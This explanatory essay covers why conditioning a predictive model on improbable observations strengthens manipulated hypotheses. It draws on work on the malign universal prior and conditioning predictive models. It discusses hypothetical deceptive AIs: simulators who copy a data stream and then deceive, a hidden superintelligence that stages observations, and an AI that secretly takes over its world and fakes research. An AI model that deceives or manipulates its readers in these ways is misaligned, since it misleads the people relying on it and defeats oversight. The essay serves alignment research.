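# Why conditioning a predictor on improbable observations strengthens manipulated hypotheses

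## Predictors, their hypotheses, and how some could be manipulated

A predictor is a system that takes a record of observations and outputs a probability for each way the record might continue. A weather model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% is a predictor. A language model in its basic form is also a predictor, because it takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next.

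AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their users intend. Some would rather build a predictor than an agent, because an agent acts on goals and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable agent has the right ones. A pure predictor has no goals for the world, but its users could still get valuable work from it by having it predict what people who do such work would write.

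Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop this idea at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They would have a powerful predictor forecast what careful human researchers would write, on alignment for instance, and then read the result. The predictor has to forecast humans, because an accurate forecast of what an unsafe AI would write is itself unsafe to read. The method can therefore yield at most what a group of very able people could produce under perfect conditions over a few years. Hubinger and colleagues hope this is enough to help align later, stronger systems. They leave partly open whether a given language model is such a predictor, since the same behaviour could come from a loose collection of heuristics or from an agent that only pretends to predict.

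Users steer a predictor with a query, which consists of an observation or premise for it to assume and a question. Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple query on a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. When they supplied the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model's continuation began with a statement that no single solution exists. This was a sensible forecast, since most documents with that title would not contain a solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is an alignment research group), the model instead produced an announcement of a full solution and began presenting it. The added words changed which sort of document was likely to follow the heading, but did not guarantee that the document would be any good.

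### Hypotheses, priors and surprisal

A hypothesis here is an account of where the predictor's data come from. Its prior is its probability before a new observation, and conditioning revises that probability in light of the observation.

Suppose a woman comes home at night and is about to switch on the hall lamp. She thinks it 98.9% likely that the lamp and the power are working, 1% likely that the bulb has burnt out, and 0.1% likely that the whole street has lost power. These three probabilities are her prior. She presses the switch and the hall stays dark. The first hypothesis gave darkness a probability of almost zero, and the other two gave it a probability of almost one. To apply Bayes' rule, as *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* states it, she multiplies her belief in each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what she saw, then rescales the results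 so that they add up to 100%. The burnt-out bulb rises to about 91% and the power cut to about 9%. Her forecasts change as well. She should now put the chance that the kitchen has no power at about one in eleven, up from one in a thousand.

Surprisal measures how unexpected an observation was. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the observation's probability, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of about one in a thousand has a surprisal of 10 bits. The woman's prior gave darkness a probability of 1.1%, so the dark hall had a surprisal of about 6.5 bits. An observation also has a separate surprisal under each hypothesis. For someone who already knew about the power cut, the dark hall would have had a surprisal of zero.

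An ideal predictor does this arithmetic whether the lamp really failed or a user only told it to assume so. It also draws conclusions about the past. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor told to assume that someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow should conclude that the treasure was already there yesterday. The user chooses the observation but has much less control over how the predictor explains it. If a query says that Evan Hubinger leaves the San Francisco Bay Area, a predictor with little information about him might conclude that he is going home to his family. A better-informed predictor would know that he grew up in the Bay Area, and might conclude that there was an earthquake.

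Users are also limited to specifying observations. They can specify that a trustworthy website carries an article reporting a solution to alignment, but not that the solution works. Hubinger and colleagues compare a predictor's source of data to a camera. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into a training set. Any chain of events that produces the right text satisfies the query. The true hypothesis is that the data come from the real process the users want to forecast. In some competing hypotheses, somebody else has chosen what the camera shows.

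### The universal prior

A prior that includes every computable hypothesis helps show how such accounts get into a predictor. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed one called the universal prior. It considers every computer program that prints a string of symbols when run without input, and gives each a weight proportional to 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. To forecast what follows 0101, the predictor compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011. The prior strongly favors simple explanations because each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. A program 20 bits longer than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight.

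The exhaustive search through programs is incomputable in practice, as *Learning Universal Predictors* points out, so researchers work with approximations. Theorists use the universal prior as an idealised picture of a predictor with very broad hypotheses and very great powers of reasoning. The prior penalises programs for their length but not for their running time, so a program of a few lines counts as a simple explanation even if it must run for longer than the age of the universe before it prints anything useful. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the prior therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which hardly fits the ordinary meaning of "simple".

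### How outsiders could plant a hypothesis

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that short, long-running programs of this sort could give agents with their own goals control over part of the universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives the fullest explanation here, using the task of forecasting what a particular person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the whole universe from its beginning. The third may well be shorter than the second, because the initial state of the universe may take fewer bits to describe than the state of the Earth, although the program must also specify where and when to find the typist. A fourth program simulates a different universe, with simpler laws, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours.

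Xu defends the fourth, which looks like an absurd detour, by imagining a programming language in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write a long program in this language is to spell out the one command that runs ordinary Python code and put the rest of the program in quotes. Nearly all of the shortest programs would therefore go through Python and inherit any security holes Python has. A simple universe whose inhabitants run simulations could be a similar detour for someone who forecasts with the universal prior.

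Christiano's argument then goes in four steps.

1. Simple programs can contain universes with intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Hobbyists have written it in as little as 6 bytes in one programming language and 96 in another. Adding a starting pattern and an instruction for reading out a result, Xu arrives at perhaps 16 bytes for a universe that produces intelligent beings, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the soft spot in this estimate. He allots it 8 bytes, on the guess that some arrangement within an eight-by-eight block of cells would do.

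2. Some of that life may reason about who uses the prior. Beings who discover that their own physics is very simple can work out that short programs generate their universe, and so that what they do makes up part of the universal prior. If people elsewhere base decisions on that prior, whoever shapes its forecasts gains influence over those people and their resources. The beings would still have to guess which feature of their world a program reads out as its result. Xu makes this vivid with a program that simulates our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. Anyone able to put iron on the Moon could write that program's output. This one is too long and arbitrary to carry much weight, so the beings would look for the shortest read-out rules they can get control of, for example a single cell sampled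 at regular intervals, and might use many of them at once.

3. It can reproduce their data stream. The beings run simulations of other civilisations, find the ones that use the prior, and send out the same bits that those users have recorded. As long as the copy is exact, the observations give no reason to drop the program. The beings can also economise. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours theirs (program length depends on the choice of programming language), and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth the trouble. By ignoring everything else, they can concentrate their efforts on the streams that remain. The true hypothesis gets no such discount, since it has to spell out which camera, on which planet, it is about.

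4. It can then change the continuation at a moment that matters. After a long run of accurate bits, the output departs from what the real process would have produced, and the users read something that serves the beings who wrote it.

The agents in this story are the simulators, and the hypothesis that they produce the data and can alter what comes next is a planted hypothesis. Its program contains only some physics and a read-out rule. The plan to predict well and then deceive comes from beings who evolve inside the simulation, so it adds nothing to the program's length. The argument depends on comparing this program with others that fit the same data. A program of sixteen bytes, or 128 bits, has a weight of only 2^−128, but its competitors have small weights too. Xu supposes that the facts of an important decision made with this particular prior amount to at least a megabyte of information,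 which is far more than it takes to specify a small universe. Every figure in this calculation is a guess, and critics dispute several of the steps, in particular whether the simulators could find out which part of their world a program reads.

Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes a use of a predictor that would be an obvious target for manipulation. Users ask the predictor what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, and the predictor will receive the actual text when the year ends. This is close to what alignment researchers would want from a predictor, because it would give them the results of a year's careful thought immediately. Aliens who can guess the data the predictor has received so far could set up many predictors with the same history and feed each one a manipulative message in place of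 the person's conclusions. A predictor that estimates which of these copies it is would then assign high probability to the aliens' message. Taylor notes that the aliens could do this without simulating anything, by populating real planets with people and interfering directly with the person in the sealed room.

In Taylor's version, the predictor no longer uses the plain universal prior, but the problem remains. David Matolcsi (2024) goes further in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. He argues that the problem depends little on Solomonoff's prior and that a more general argument can replace the one based on it. If he is right, the danger extends to any predictor with broad enough hypotheses about where its data come from.

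### An AI already in the world

In a hidden-AI hypothesis, the manipulation happens in the real world rather than in another universe. By the date the query concerns, a manipulative AI already exists and arranges what people observe. Hubinger and colleagues introduce the idea with chess. Someone who found the record of an exceptionally strong game in 1990 would have credited exceptional human players. By 2022, a strong enough game was almost certainly the work of a machine. As AI systems improve, an impressive piece of work, including research, becomes stronger evidence that an AI produced it. If a predictor is told to assume that a full solution to alignment appears a year from now, it has to weigh the chance that people found one against the chance that a deceptive AI published something in its place to manipulate its readers. The people who read it early, through the predictor, are among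 the possible targets.

For this to happen, the predictor only has to assign a nonzero probability to a malign superintelligence existing and be able to guess what one would write. It does not have to be superintelligent itself, and its training data does not have to contain any examples of such an AI. Hubinger and colleagues think that even a rough guess at a malign superintelligence's output could be dangerous to act on.

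Under a hidden-AI hypothesis, the data still come from the real camera, which faithfully records scenes that an AI has staged. Under a planted hypothesis, the camera itself is a copy, and those who run it can stop imitating the real one at any point, in ways that no event on Earth could cause. If a predictor's hypotheses cover only one specific physical source of data, such as the actual collection of web pages, the planted hypothesis is ruled out because a simulated camera is a different camera. The hidden-AI hypothesis remains, because its data still come from the right camera. Users can make the hidden-AI hypothesis less probable by asking about the past, since an AI able to stage the news was less likely to exist in 2000 than it is today. Hubinger and colleagues see no similar way to make the planted hypothesis less probable, because simulators could just as well be running a copy of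 the year 2000.

Predictors can still be worth using despite the risk of manipulation. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, James Lucassen (2022) judged the risk of a manipulated answer to be very low at the time, and thought it worth accepting to reduce the chance of running out of time to solve alignment. But the most helpful queries tend to condition on improbable observations. For example, hardly anyone expects a complete solution to alignment to appear next month, so a user who wants to read one has to tell the predictor to assume that it does. Conditioning on something that unlikely can strengthen the planted and hidden-AI hypotheses relative to the true one.

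## How an improbable observation shifts weight between hypotheses

To compare just two hypotheses, it is easiest to work with odds, the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. Alan Turing used odds to break codes in the Second World War. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, calls this form of Bayes' rule the factor principle:

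new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Neither probability needs rescaling, because both would be divided by the same total, which cancels out.

In one of Turing's examples, only three messages of a new type of cipher traffic are available, and all three have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. He guesses that the prior probability of a rule that puts VG there is about one in five million. If the rule exists, all three messages were certain to have VG in that place. If the letters are random, each message has a 1 in 676 chance of having it there, and the chance that all three do is about 1 in 309 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 309 million, and multiplying it by prior odds of one to five million gives about 60 to 1 in favor of the rule.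 The rule becomes the more probable hypothesis, despite its low prior, because the messages would be so improbable if the letters were random.

A planted hypothesis can overtake the true one in the same way. Suppose the planted hypothesis starts with a share of one in a million, and the true hypothesis has nearly all the rest. Users then tell the predictor to assume an observation that has probability x under the true hypothesis. If the simulators anticipated this query and made their data fit it, the observation has probability 1 under the planted hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is 1/x. Whether they could anticipate the query is a separate question. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* uses the same ratio for a hidden AI that can bring about whatever the users specify.

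| Probability of the query under the true hypothesis | New odds, planted to true | Share of the planted hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The share of probability on manipulated hypotheses at first grows roughly in proportion to the improbability of the query and stays small. Then it rises steeply, from 9% for a query with a probability of 1 in 100,000 to 91% for one with a probability of 1 in 10 million. People are not good at judging probabilities this small, and a user who misjudges one by a factor of a hundred could mistake a dangerous query for a fairly safe one.

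In real data, the true hypothesis seldom loses as much weight as it does in the last row, because one-in-a-billion events are as rare as it implies. But a user can type a one-in-a-billion premise in a few seconds, and the predictor has to treat it as something that happened.

### The same sum in bits

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The planted hypothesis gains the surprisal of the query under the true hypothesis, minus its surprisal under the planted hypothesis. (Turing added up evidence in this way too. His unit, the deciban, is about a third of a bit.)

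Suppose the planted hypothesis starts at odds of 2^−20 against the true one, or about one in a million. The query has a surprisal of 30 bits under the true hypothesis and 5 bits under the planted one. The planted hypothesis therefore gains 25 bits, which brings the odds to 2^5, or 32 to 1 in its favor, and gives it about 97% of the weight. This happens even though the simulators were far from certain what the users would ask, giving the query a probability of only 1 in 32. Their uncertainty reduced the gain from 30 bits to 25, but 20 would have been enough to make the odds even.

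The gain can be much larger than this. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a well-known textbook on probability, discusses an extreme case in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*. In experiments reported in 1954, Mrs Gloria Stewart tried to guess hidden cards 37,100 times. With a one-in-five chance on each card, she should have been right about 7,420 times, give or take 77. Her reported score was 9,410. *miracles and why not to believe them*, a blog post that goes through Jaynes's calculation, gives the probability of this score under pure chance as about 3.15 × 10^−139, which is a surprisal of about 460 bits. If she had a 25.36% chance of guessing each card, the probability of exactly that score would be roughly 1 in 210, or about 8 bits. Telepathy of that strength therefore gains about 452 bits on chance. Someone who considered only these two hypotheses, and began with even a slight belief in telepathy,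 would end up giving it a probability with over a hundred nines after the decimal point.

Jaynes was not persuaded, because a third hypothesis, deception, could also explain the report. He uses the word for anything from a slip in the record-keeping to a hidden mirror or outright fraud. Deception can produce a score of 9,410 about as easily as telepathy can, so it gains about the same 452 bits. Jaynes thought each form of deception more probable than telepathy both before and after he saw the data. The more improbable the score was under honest chance, the more strongly he believed in deception.

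Readers later applied this argument to Jaynes's own work. He and G. L. Bretthorst had developed a method for analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, but readers found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans than that any new method could be so good. Jaynes thought they would have accepted a claim of a 50% improvement at once. The larger claim was true, and the two eventually convinced people by giving away the software so that doubters could test it on their own data. Someone who queries a predictor about an imaginary breakthrough cannot provide a test like this.

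### When improbability makes no difference

An extremely improbable observation doesn't change the odds between two hypotheses if it is equally improbable under both. Suppose a query specifies the exact results of thirty coin tosses, and nothing else in the query depends on them. Any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a billion, as in the last row of the table. If the tosses are just as random in the simulators' copy of the world as in the real one, the sequence has a surprisal of 30 bits under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the planted hypothesis keeps its starting share of one in a million.

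Ordinary text has the same property. Suppose each word on a page has, on average, a probability of one in sixteen given the words before it. A page of 500 words then has a surprisal of 2,000 bits. If the simulators reproduce the real source exactly, the page has the same probability under the planted hypothesis, and the odds do not change. Even a long, uneventful record therefore provides no evidence against the careful copy in Christiano's argument.

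The result of thirty coin tosses can favor one hypothesis over another if somebody has a reason to want that result. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a lucky output from a true random number generator could make a predictor suspect a simulation, because lucky outputs are convenient in one. The surprisal under the true hypothesis is still 30 bits. But if simulators tend to arrange lucky results, the result is less surprising under the planted hypothesis, which gains the difference relative to the true one.

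### What a share of the weight buys

A planted hypothesis influences the predictor's answers in proportion to its share of the total weight. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter writes the predictor's output as a mixture, an average of all the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by the hypotheses' current weights. If a certain text is sure to follow under the planted hypothesis and almost impossible under the true one, the predictor gives that text a probability about equal to the planted hypothesis's share.

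Users who want a long answer usually sample it word by word from the probabilities the predictor assigns. This is mathematically the same as choosing one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its share, and sampling the whole answer from it. In Hutter's formula the weights change after every symbol, so if only the planted hypothesis makes the sampled first sentence likely, its share jumps and the rest of the answer will probably come from it too. With a share of 0.1%, about one answer in a thousand comes entirely from the simulators, and the other 999 are unaffected.

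Asking for the single most probable text instead would not avoid the risk. Under the true hypothesis, a person might write any of an enormous number of essays, each with a minute probability. If simulators always supply the same essay, that essay receives all of their hypothesis's probability. Even if that is only 0.1%, the essay could easily be the most probable text.

A hypothesis with a minority of the weight can change what users decide when the answer is a forecast rather than an essay. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, Matolcsi imagines an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose users must choose between going to war with aliens and giving in to their demands. The oracle's advice depends on whether it expects the President to approve of the outcome ten years later. Simulators who favor the aliens show the President disapproving after a war and approving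 after a surrender.

Suppose, for illustration, that under the true hypothesis approval has a probability of 70% after a war and 40% after a surrender, while under the planted hypothesis the probabilities are 0% and 100%. If the planted hypothesis has a share of 24%, the mixture gives about 53% for war and 54% for surrender, so the advice changes from war to surrender. If the true probabilities were 51% and 50%, a share of 1% would be enough. A planted hypothesis can therefore change a close decision while it is still much less likely than the true one.

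### A ceiling on the share

Users will rarely know how probable a planted hypothesis makes their query. They can still put an upper limit on its new share, using only its starting share and the predictor's overall probability for the query, which averages over all the hypotheses by weight. Call the planted hypothesis H and the query A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* lists this among the basic consequences of the definition of conditional probability:

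P(H) = P(A) × P(H given A) + P(not A) × P(H given not A)

The second product cannot be negative, so the first cannot be larger than P(H). Dividing by P(A) gives the ceiling:

P(H given A) ≤ P(H) / P(A)

If H starts with a share of one in a million and the query A has an overall probability of 1 in 100, H's share after conditioning is at most 1 in 10,000. The simulators cannot exceed this limit, however clever they are. A larger share would require the probability that H and A are both true to be greater than the probability that H is true, which is impossible.

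The ceiling also applies to a group of hypotheses. If H stands for "some manipulated hypothesis is true", P(H) is the combined prior probability of every plot the predictor considers. Users need some estimate of that total, but they do not have to list the plots or work out which of them anticipated the question.

A planted hypothesis reaches the ceiling exactly when it gives the query a probability of 1. In the last row of the table, the query has a probability of one in a billion under the true hypothesis. The predictor's overall probability for the query is slightly over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the planted hypothesis. Dividing the planted hypothesis's share, one in a million, by this total gives 99.9%, as before. Someone who used the predictor's overall probability to measure the risk would see about one in a million, and could not tell from that number alone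 that the real world almost never produces such an observation.

### The probability floor

The ceiling also shows where a manipulated answer becomes as likely as a true one. The planted hypothesis cannot have more than half the weight as long as the query's overall probability is at least twice its starting share. Call the starting share s, and suppose again that the true hypothesis has the rest and that the query is certain under the planted hypothesis. The overall probability of the query is then s + (1 − s)x. Setting this equal to 2s and solving for x gives

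x = s / (1 − s)

This is the probability floor, and it equals the planted hypothesis's starting odds. When the starting share is small, the odds and the share are almost equal, which is why the table reaches 50% at one in a million.

If the planted hypothesis gives the query a probability q that is less than 1, the factor principle lowers the floor to the starting odds multiplied by q. For example, if the simulators had a 1 in 100 chance of matching the query, the floor would fall from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million.

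Hubinger and colleagues use the hidden-AI hypothesis to derive a floor on the probability of a manipulated answer. Users might try to make a hidden AI less likely by specifying events that would slow AI development, such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. But a malign superintelligence that already exists and can fake any observation can fake these events too. No condition about the future can then push the probability of a manipulated answer below the probability the predictor assigns to such an AI existing today. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning on anything less probable than this baseline should be expected to produce the superintelligence's output. They add in a footnote that the floor falls accordingly if the AI is not certain to match the observation, which agrees with the factor q.

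Their "probability" has to mean the probability that the observation comes about naturally, without the AI. If an existing AI would match any observation for certain, the overall probability of every observation is at least as high as the baseline, so no query could fall below it. On the natural reading, their conclusion is correct, but a large baseline is slightly too low to serve as the boundary. For a baseline of 20%, the starting odds are 1 to 4, so the boundary is 25%. A query with a natural probability of 22% is above the baseline but still makes a manipulated answer more likely than a true one. With a baseline of one in a million, the difference is too small to matter.

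The probabilities in these formulas are the predictor's, and users may not share them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a predictor that understands international politics better than its users and considers a major nuclear war extremely unlikely. The users might think such a war quite plausible and condition on it without realising that the predictor's probability for it is below the floor.

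According to Hubinger and colleagues, the probability that the predictor's data come from a simulation sets a floor on how improbable a safe query can be, as does the probability that a hidden AI exists. If both hypotheses are certain to produce the query, the floor for manipulation of either kind is their combined starting share divided by the share of the true hypothesis. In practice the larger share largely determines the floor, so driving a hidden AI's probability down to one in a billion achieves little if the probability of simulation is still one in a million.

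A query exactly at the floor gets a manipulated answer half the time (assuming there are only the two hypotheses), so staying just above the floor doesn't guarantee a good answer. Users who want a lower risk can use the ceiling to set a stricter limit. The planted hypothesis's share stays at or below 1% if the query's overall probability is at least a hundred times that hypothesis's starting share.

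### How mild conditions add up

Useful queries often contain several conditions, none of which looks extreme. Turing gives an example of how such evidence combines, using made-up statistics. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The man in the example died in bed, which is 8/3 times as likely if he died of heart failure as if he died of something else. His father died of heart failure, which has a factor of 12/5, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which has a factor of 10. Only the last is strong evidence by itself, but the three factors multiply to 64, which raises the odds of heart failure from 1 to 4 to 16 to 1. Turing could multiply them only because he assumed that, once the cause of death is known, none of the facts makes the others more or less likely.

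When conditions do affect each other, the chain rule of probability still applies. As Hutter writes it, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item multiplied by the probability of each later item given all the items before it.

Imagine a query that describes a world in which

- an accident sets back the production of AI chips,
- the major powers then agree to limit AI development,
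- governments pay for a large alignment research programme,
- the programme runs for ten years without interruption, and
- its researchers publish a solution that leading experts accept.

Suppose each of these five conditions has a probability of 1 in 16 given the ones before it, which is a surprisal of 4 bits. A user might not hesitate over any of them. Together they have a surprisal of 20 bits, or a probability of about one in a million. If a planted hypothesis starts at odds of 2^−20 against the true hypothesis and is certain to produce the whole story, conditioning on all five makes the two equally probable.

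A condition that follows from earlier ones shifts almost no weight between the hypotheses. Once the query includes the agreement between the major powers, newspaper reports of the agreement are close to certain under both hypotheses. The simulators' uncertainty adds up across conditions, as the conditions' improbability does. If the simulators had only an even chance of matching each of the five conditions, the story would have a surprisal of 5 bits under the planted hypothesis. That hypothesis would then gain 15 bits instead of 20, and its share would be about 3%.

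Conditions multiply like this only within a single query. Suppose the planted hypothesis again starts at one in a million, and a user has ten conditions, each with a probability of one in four. If the user puts all ten into one query, and each still has a probability of one in four given the others, their joint probability is about one in a million, and the planted hypothesis may end up with half the weight. If the user instead asks ten separate queries with one condition each, the planted hypothesis gets at most about four millionths of the weight each time, so the chance that any of the ten answers is manipulated is at most about 1 in 25,000.

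Users lose this advantage if they put the answer to one query into the next. Someone might ask for a year of research, then tell the predictor to assume that this research already exists and ask for another year's worth. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this compounds the improbability, because a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. With each round, the probability that the whole series arose naturally falls closer to the probability that an AI was there from the start and faked it, which hardly changes. The process has a limit, since the predictor will eventually infer, correctly, that the research came from a predictor like itself. Hubinger and colleagues consider even that conclusion dangerous, because the predictor may not take the most likely such system to be an aligned one.

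## Which explanations gain, and whether they could have foreseen the query

An improbable query strengthens every hypothesis that gave it a higher probability than the true hypothesis did, and many of those hypotheses involve no manipulation. Suppose users tell a predictor to assume that *The Definitive Alignment Textbook* appeared online this morning, with endorsements from leading researchers. The textbook could be a joke, something a user typed into a predictor, the predictor's own work, or something put there by a hidden AI or simulators. People could also really have written it, in a world that differs from ours in other ways too. Hubinger and colleagues discuss all of these possibilities and consider only some of them dangerous.

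### Explanations that spoil the answer

Hubinger and colleagues point out that the textbook's title would also suit an April Fools' post. A predictor that favors this explanation will produce a parody. Contradictions in the query can have a similar effect. If users supply a video in which objects slightly violate the laws of physics, the predictor may treat it as a scene from an animated film.

Hubinger and colleagues found weak evidence of this in a version of GPT-3.5 from 2022. They showed it extracts from newspaper articles and asked whether the articles were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But the effect was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. They weakly believe that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

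A text may also exist because somebody typed it into a predictor. The training data very likely contain such prompts. If a premise is improbable enough, it is more likely that a user is asking about it than that it happened. The predictor might then write what a person would add to the prompt, or whatever comes next in a database of prompts.

Users would find it hard to disguise a prompt as a real observation, because some things are much easier to check than to fake. RSA-2048, for example, is a very large number published as a factoring challenge. A predictor can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but users who don't know the factors cannot put them into a fake document from the future. Hubinger and colleagues therefore doubt that users can keep a capable predictor from recognising prompts. They would rather have one that recognises a prompt and still forecasts what would follow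 if the premise were true.

A parody or a continuation of the prompt is useless to someone who wanted research, but nobody has designed it to mislead them. Hubinger and colleagues think neither is likely to threaten human survival. They also expect companies to stop models from merely continuing prompts for commercial reasons, since hardly anyone could use a model that only extends their questions.

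The predictor may also infer that it wrote the text itself. This can easily happen with long answers, because the predictor conditions on each sampled piece when it produces the next. If it infers this, it may forecast its own next output, and then any continuation is a correct forecast. By itself this only makes the answer arbitrary, but Hubinger and colleagues see two ways for it to become dangerous.

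- The predictor may start to forecast AI systems in general, including hostile ones.
- It may start to take account of what its forecasts do to the world. If it forecasts that a share price will fall, and its users sell their shares in response, the price does fall. A predictor that looks for forecasts that make themselves come true would be steering events, and it would tend to steer them towards whatever is easiest to predict.

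### Explanations that endanger the user

If a hidden AI or simulators arranged the text, they wrote the answer to influence its readers. Hubinger and colleagues assume as a working rule that reading a predictor's forecast of what a malign superintelligence would write is always fatal.

A predictor can attribute a text to an AI even when nothing in the query is sinister. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and the model produced a short, bland essay that ended by crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author immediately after the heading, with no essay in between, the model produced "Sophia". This suggests that the model inferred an AI author from the essay it had just written. They acknowledge that the attribution could also have been a side effect of the extra training that had turned this version into an assistant. Such an inference is harmless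 when the AI author only writes bland essays, but dangerous when the most likely AI author is hostile.

People inside the predicted world could also become suspicious. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes its decisions by having a language model simulate interviews with Bill Gates. They suggest that the simulated Gates might notice that somebody is running a company on his answers and conclude that he is in a simulation, but they do not know how he would react.

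### An explanation that helps

Hubinger and colleagues suggest in a footnote that people might have written the textbook in a world where alignment research is further ahead. A predictor told to assume exceptionally good research today could infer other differences, such as the field having started decades earlier, and then forecast what researchers in that world would write. The answer still comes from people, so the users get what they wanted.

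Hubinger and colleagues add that worlds like this limit how improbable the query can be, and therefore how strange the predictor's explanations can get. This agrees with the ceiling on a manipulated hypothesis's share, which is its starting share divided by the query's overall probability. Every harmless way for the query to come true raises that probability and so lowers the ceiling. But these worlds require a past that contradicts the training data, and the predictor may give such a past very little weight.

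### How the explanations divide the weight

The table applies Bayes' rule to made-up figures for a textbook that had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the world as the predictor knows it.

| Explanation | Starting share | Probability of the query | Share after the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote it, in the world as the predictor knows it | nearly 99% | 1 in a billion | 0.05% |
| People wrote it, in a world where the field is further ahead | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
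| It is fiction | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| It is a prompt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| Simulators or a hidden AI arranged it | 1 in a million | 1 | 47% |

If the first explanation were the only alternative, the manipulated one would have 99.9% of the weight. The harmless explanations reduce this to 47%, much as the possibility of deception kept Jaynes from believing in telepathy.

The improvement nearly disappears, because users who want research will discard parodies and extended prompts and ask again until they get an answer that reads like a real textbook. In this example, about 99% of such answers come from the manipulators, assuming that nothing else about the answers reveals their source.

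Attempts to prevent useless answers can also increase the proportion of manipulated ones. To rule out a joke, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations to the query, for example that the textbook is still online several days later, that it did not appear on 1 April, that news reports and technical analyses discuss it, and that researchers have signed statements that can be checked cryptographically. These additions make fiction much less likely. But they also make the query less probable under the true hypothesis, while simulators who control the whole data stream can supply all of them.

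### How much depends on foresight

The last row of the table assumes that the manipulators are certain to produce exactly what users specify. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* makes the same assumption explicitly. In its hidden-AI hypothesis, the AI can work out which conditions users in other possible worlds would ask for, and arrange its own world to meet them with a probability of about 1.

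Adam Jermyn, who worked with Hubinger on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, was struck by how much the argument depends on this assumption. In a comment on the post, he supposed that the AI has to guess the condition and succeeds with probability p. If the condition has a natural probability of x, the likelihood ratio is then p/x instead of 1/x. That ratio could easily be less than 1, which would make the query evidence against manipulation.

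He suggested that users could force the AI to guess. For example, they might think of ten strategies that would work equally well and choose one at random, so the AI would have at most a 1 in 10 chance of matching their choice. There might even be a thousand weather patterns that would push politics in the predicted world in a useful direction, and users could pick one of those at random.

James Lucassen replied that choosing the condition at random probably gains nothing over using a less specific condition. Suppose there are four mutually exclusive events, each with a natural probability of 1 in 8. The users choose one at random and the AI stages one at random, so the AI matches their choice one time in four. The likelihood ratio is 1/4 divided by 1/8, which is 2. If the users instead condition on any one of the four events happening, the natural probability is 1 in 2 and the AI can guarantee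 it, so the ratio is again 2.

The same holds for any number of mutually exclusive events. If there are k of them, each with probability x, the AI matches a random choice with probability 1/k, and the likelihood ratio is 1/(kx). This is also the ratio for the less specific condition that one of the events happens, which has probability kx. The ratio is at least 1 because kx can't be more than 1. If the events could instead all happen together, the AI could stage every one of them and be sure of a match.

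Jermyn accepted the argument and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that achieves their goal. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choice altogether.

Random choice can still help users who cannot express the less specific condition. In the scheme that Lucassen describes, users write fake news articles and research papers for the predictor to condition on, so a weather report, for example, has to describe particular weather. Suppose each of Jermyn's thousand patterns has a natural probability of 1 in 5,000. If users always choose the same pattern and the AI knows which, the likelihood ratio is 5,000. If they choose at random, it is only 5. An AI that does not know which patterns are on the list will match the choice even less often, and the ratio could fall below 1, as Jermyn hoped.

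### Why manipulators might foresee the question

Users' goals are often easier to guess than the weather. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes a hypothetical AI that has secretly taken over its world. The AI suspects that it may be part of a predictor's forecast, and it expects people elsewhere to ask for a world with a thousand years of alignment research. So it has its humans carry out a thousand years of fake research. This takes very little of its resources, because it controls whole galaxies.

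The AI in this story doesn't have to guess the exact wording of a query. A world that appears to have had a long, peaceful and successful research programme would satisfy many queries, just as an AI could stage several compatible events at once.

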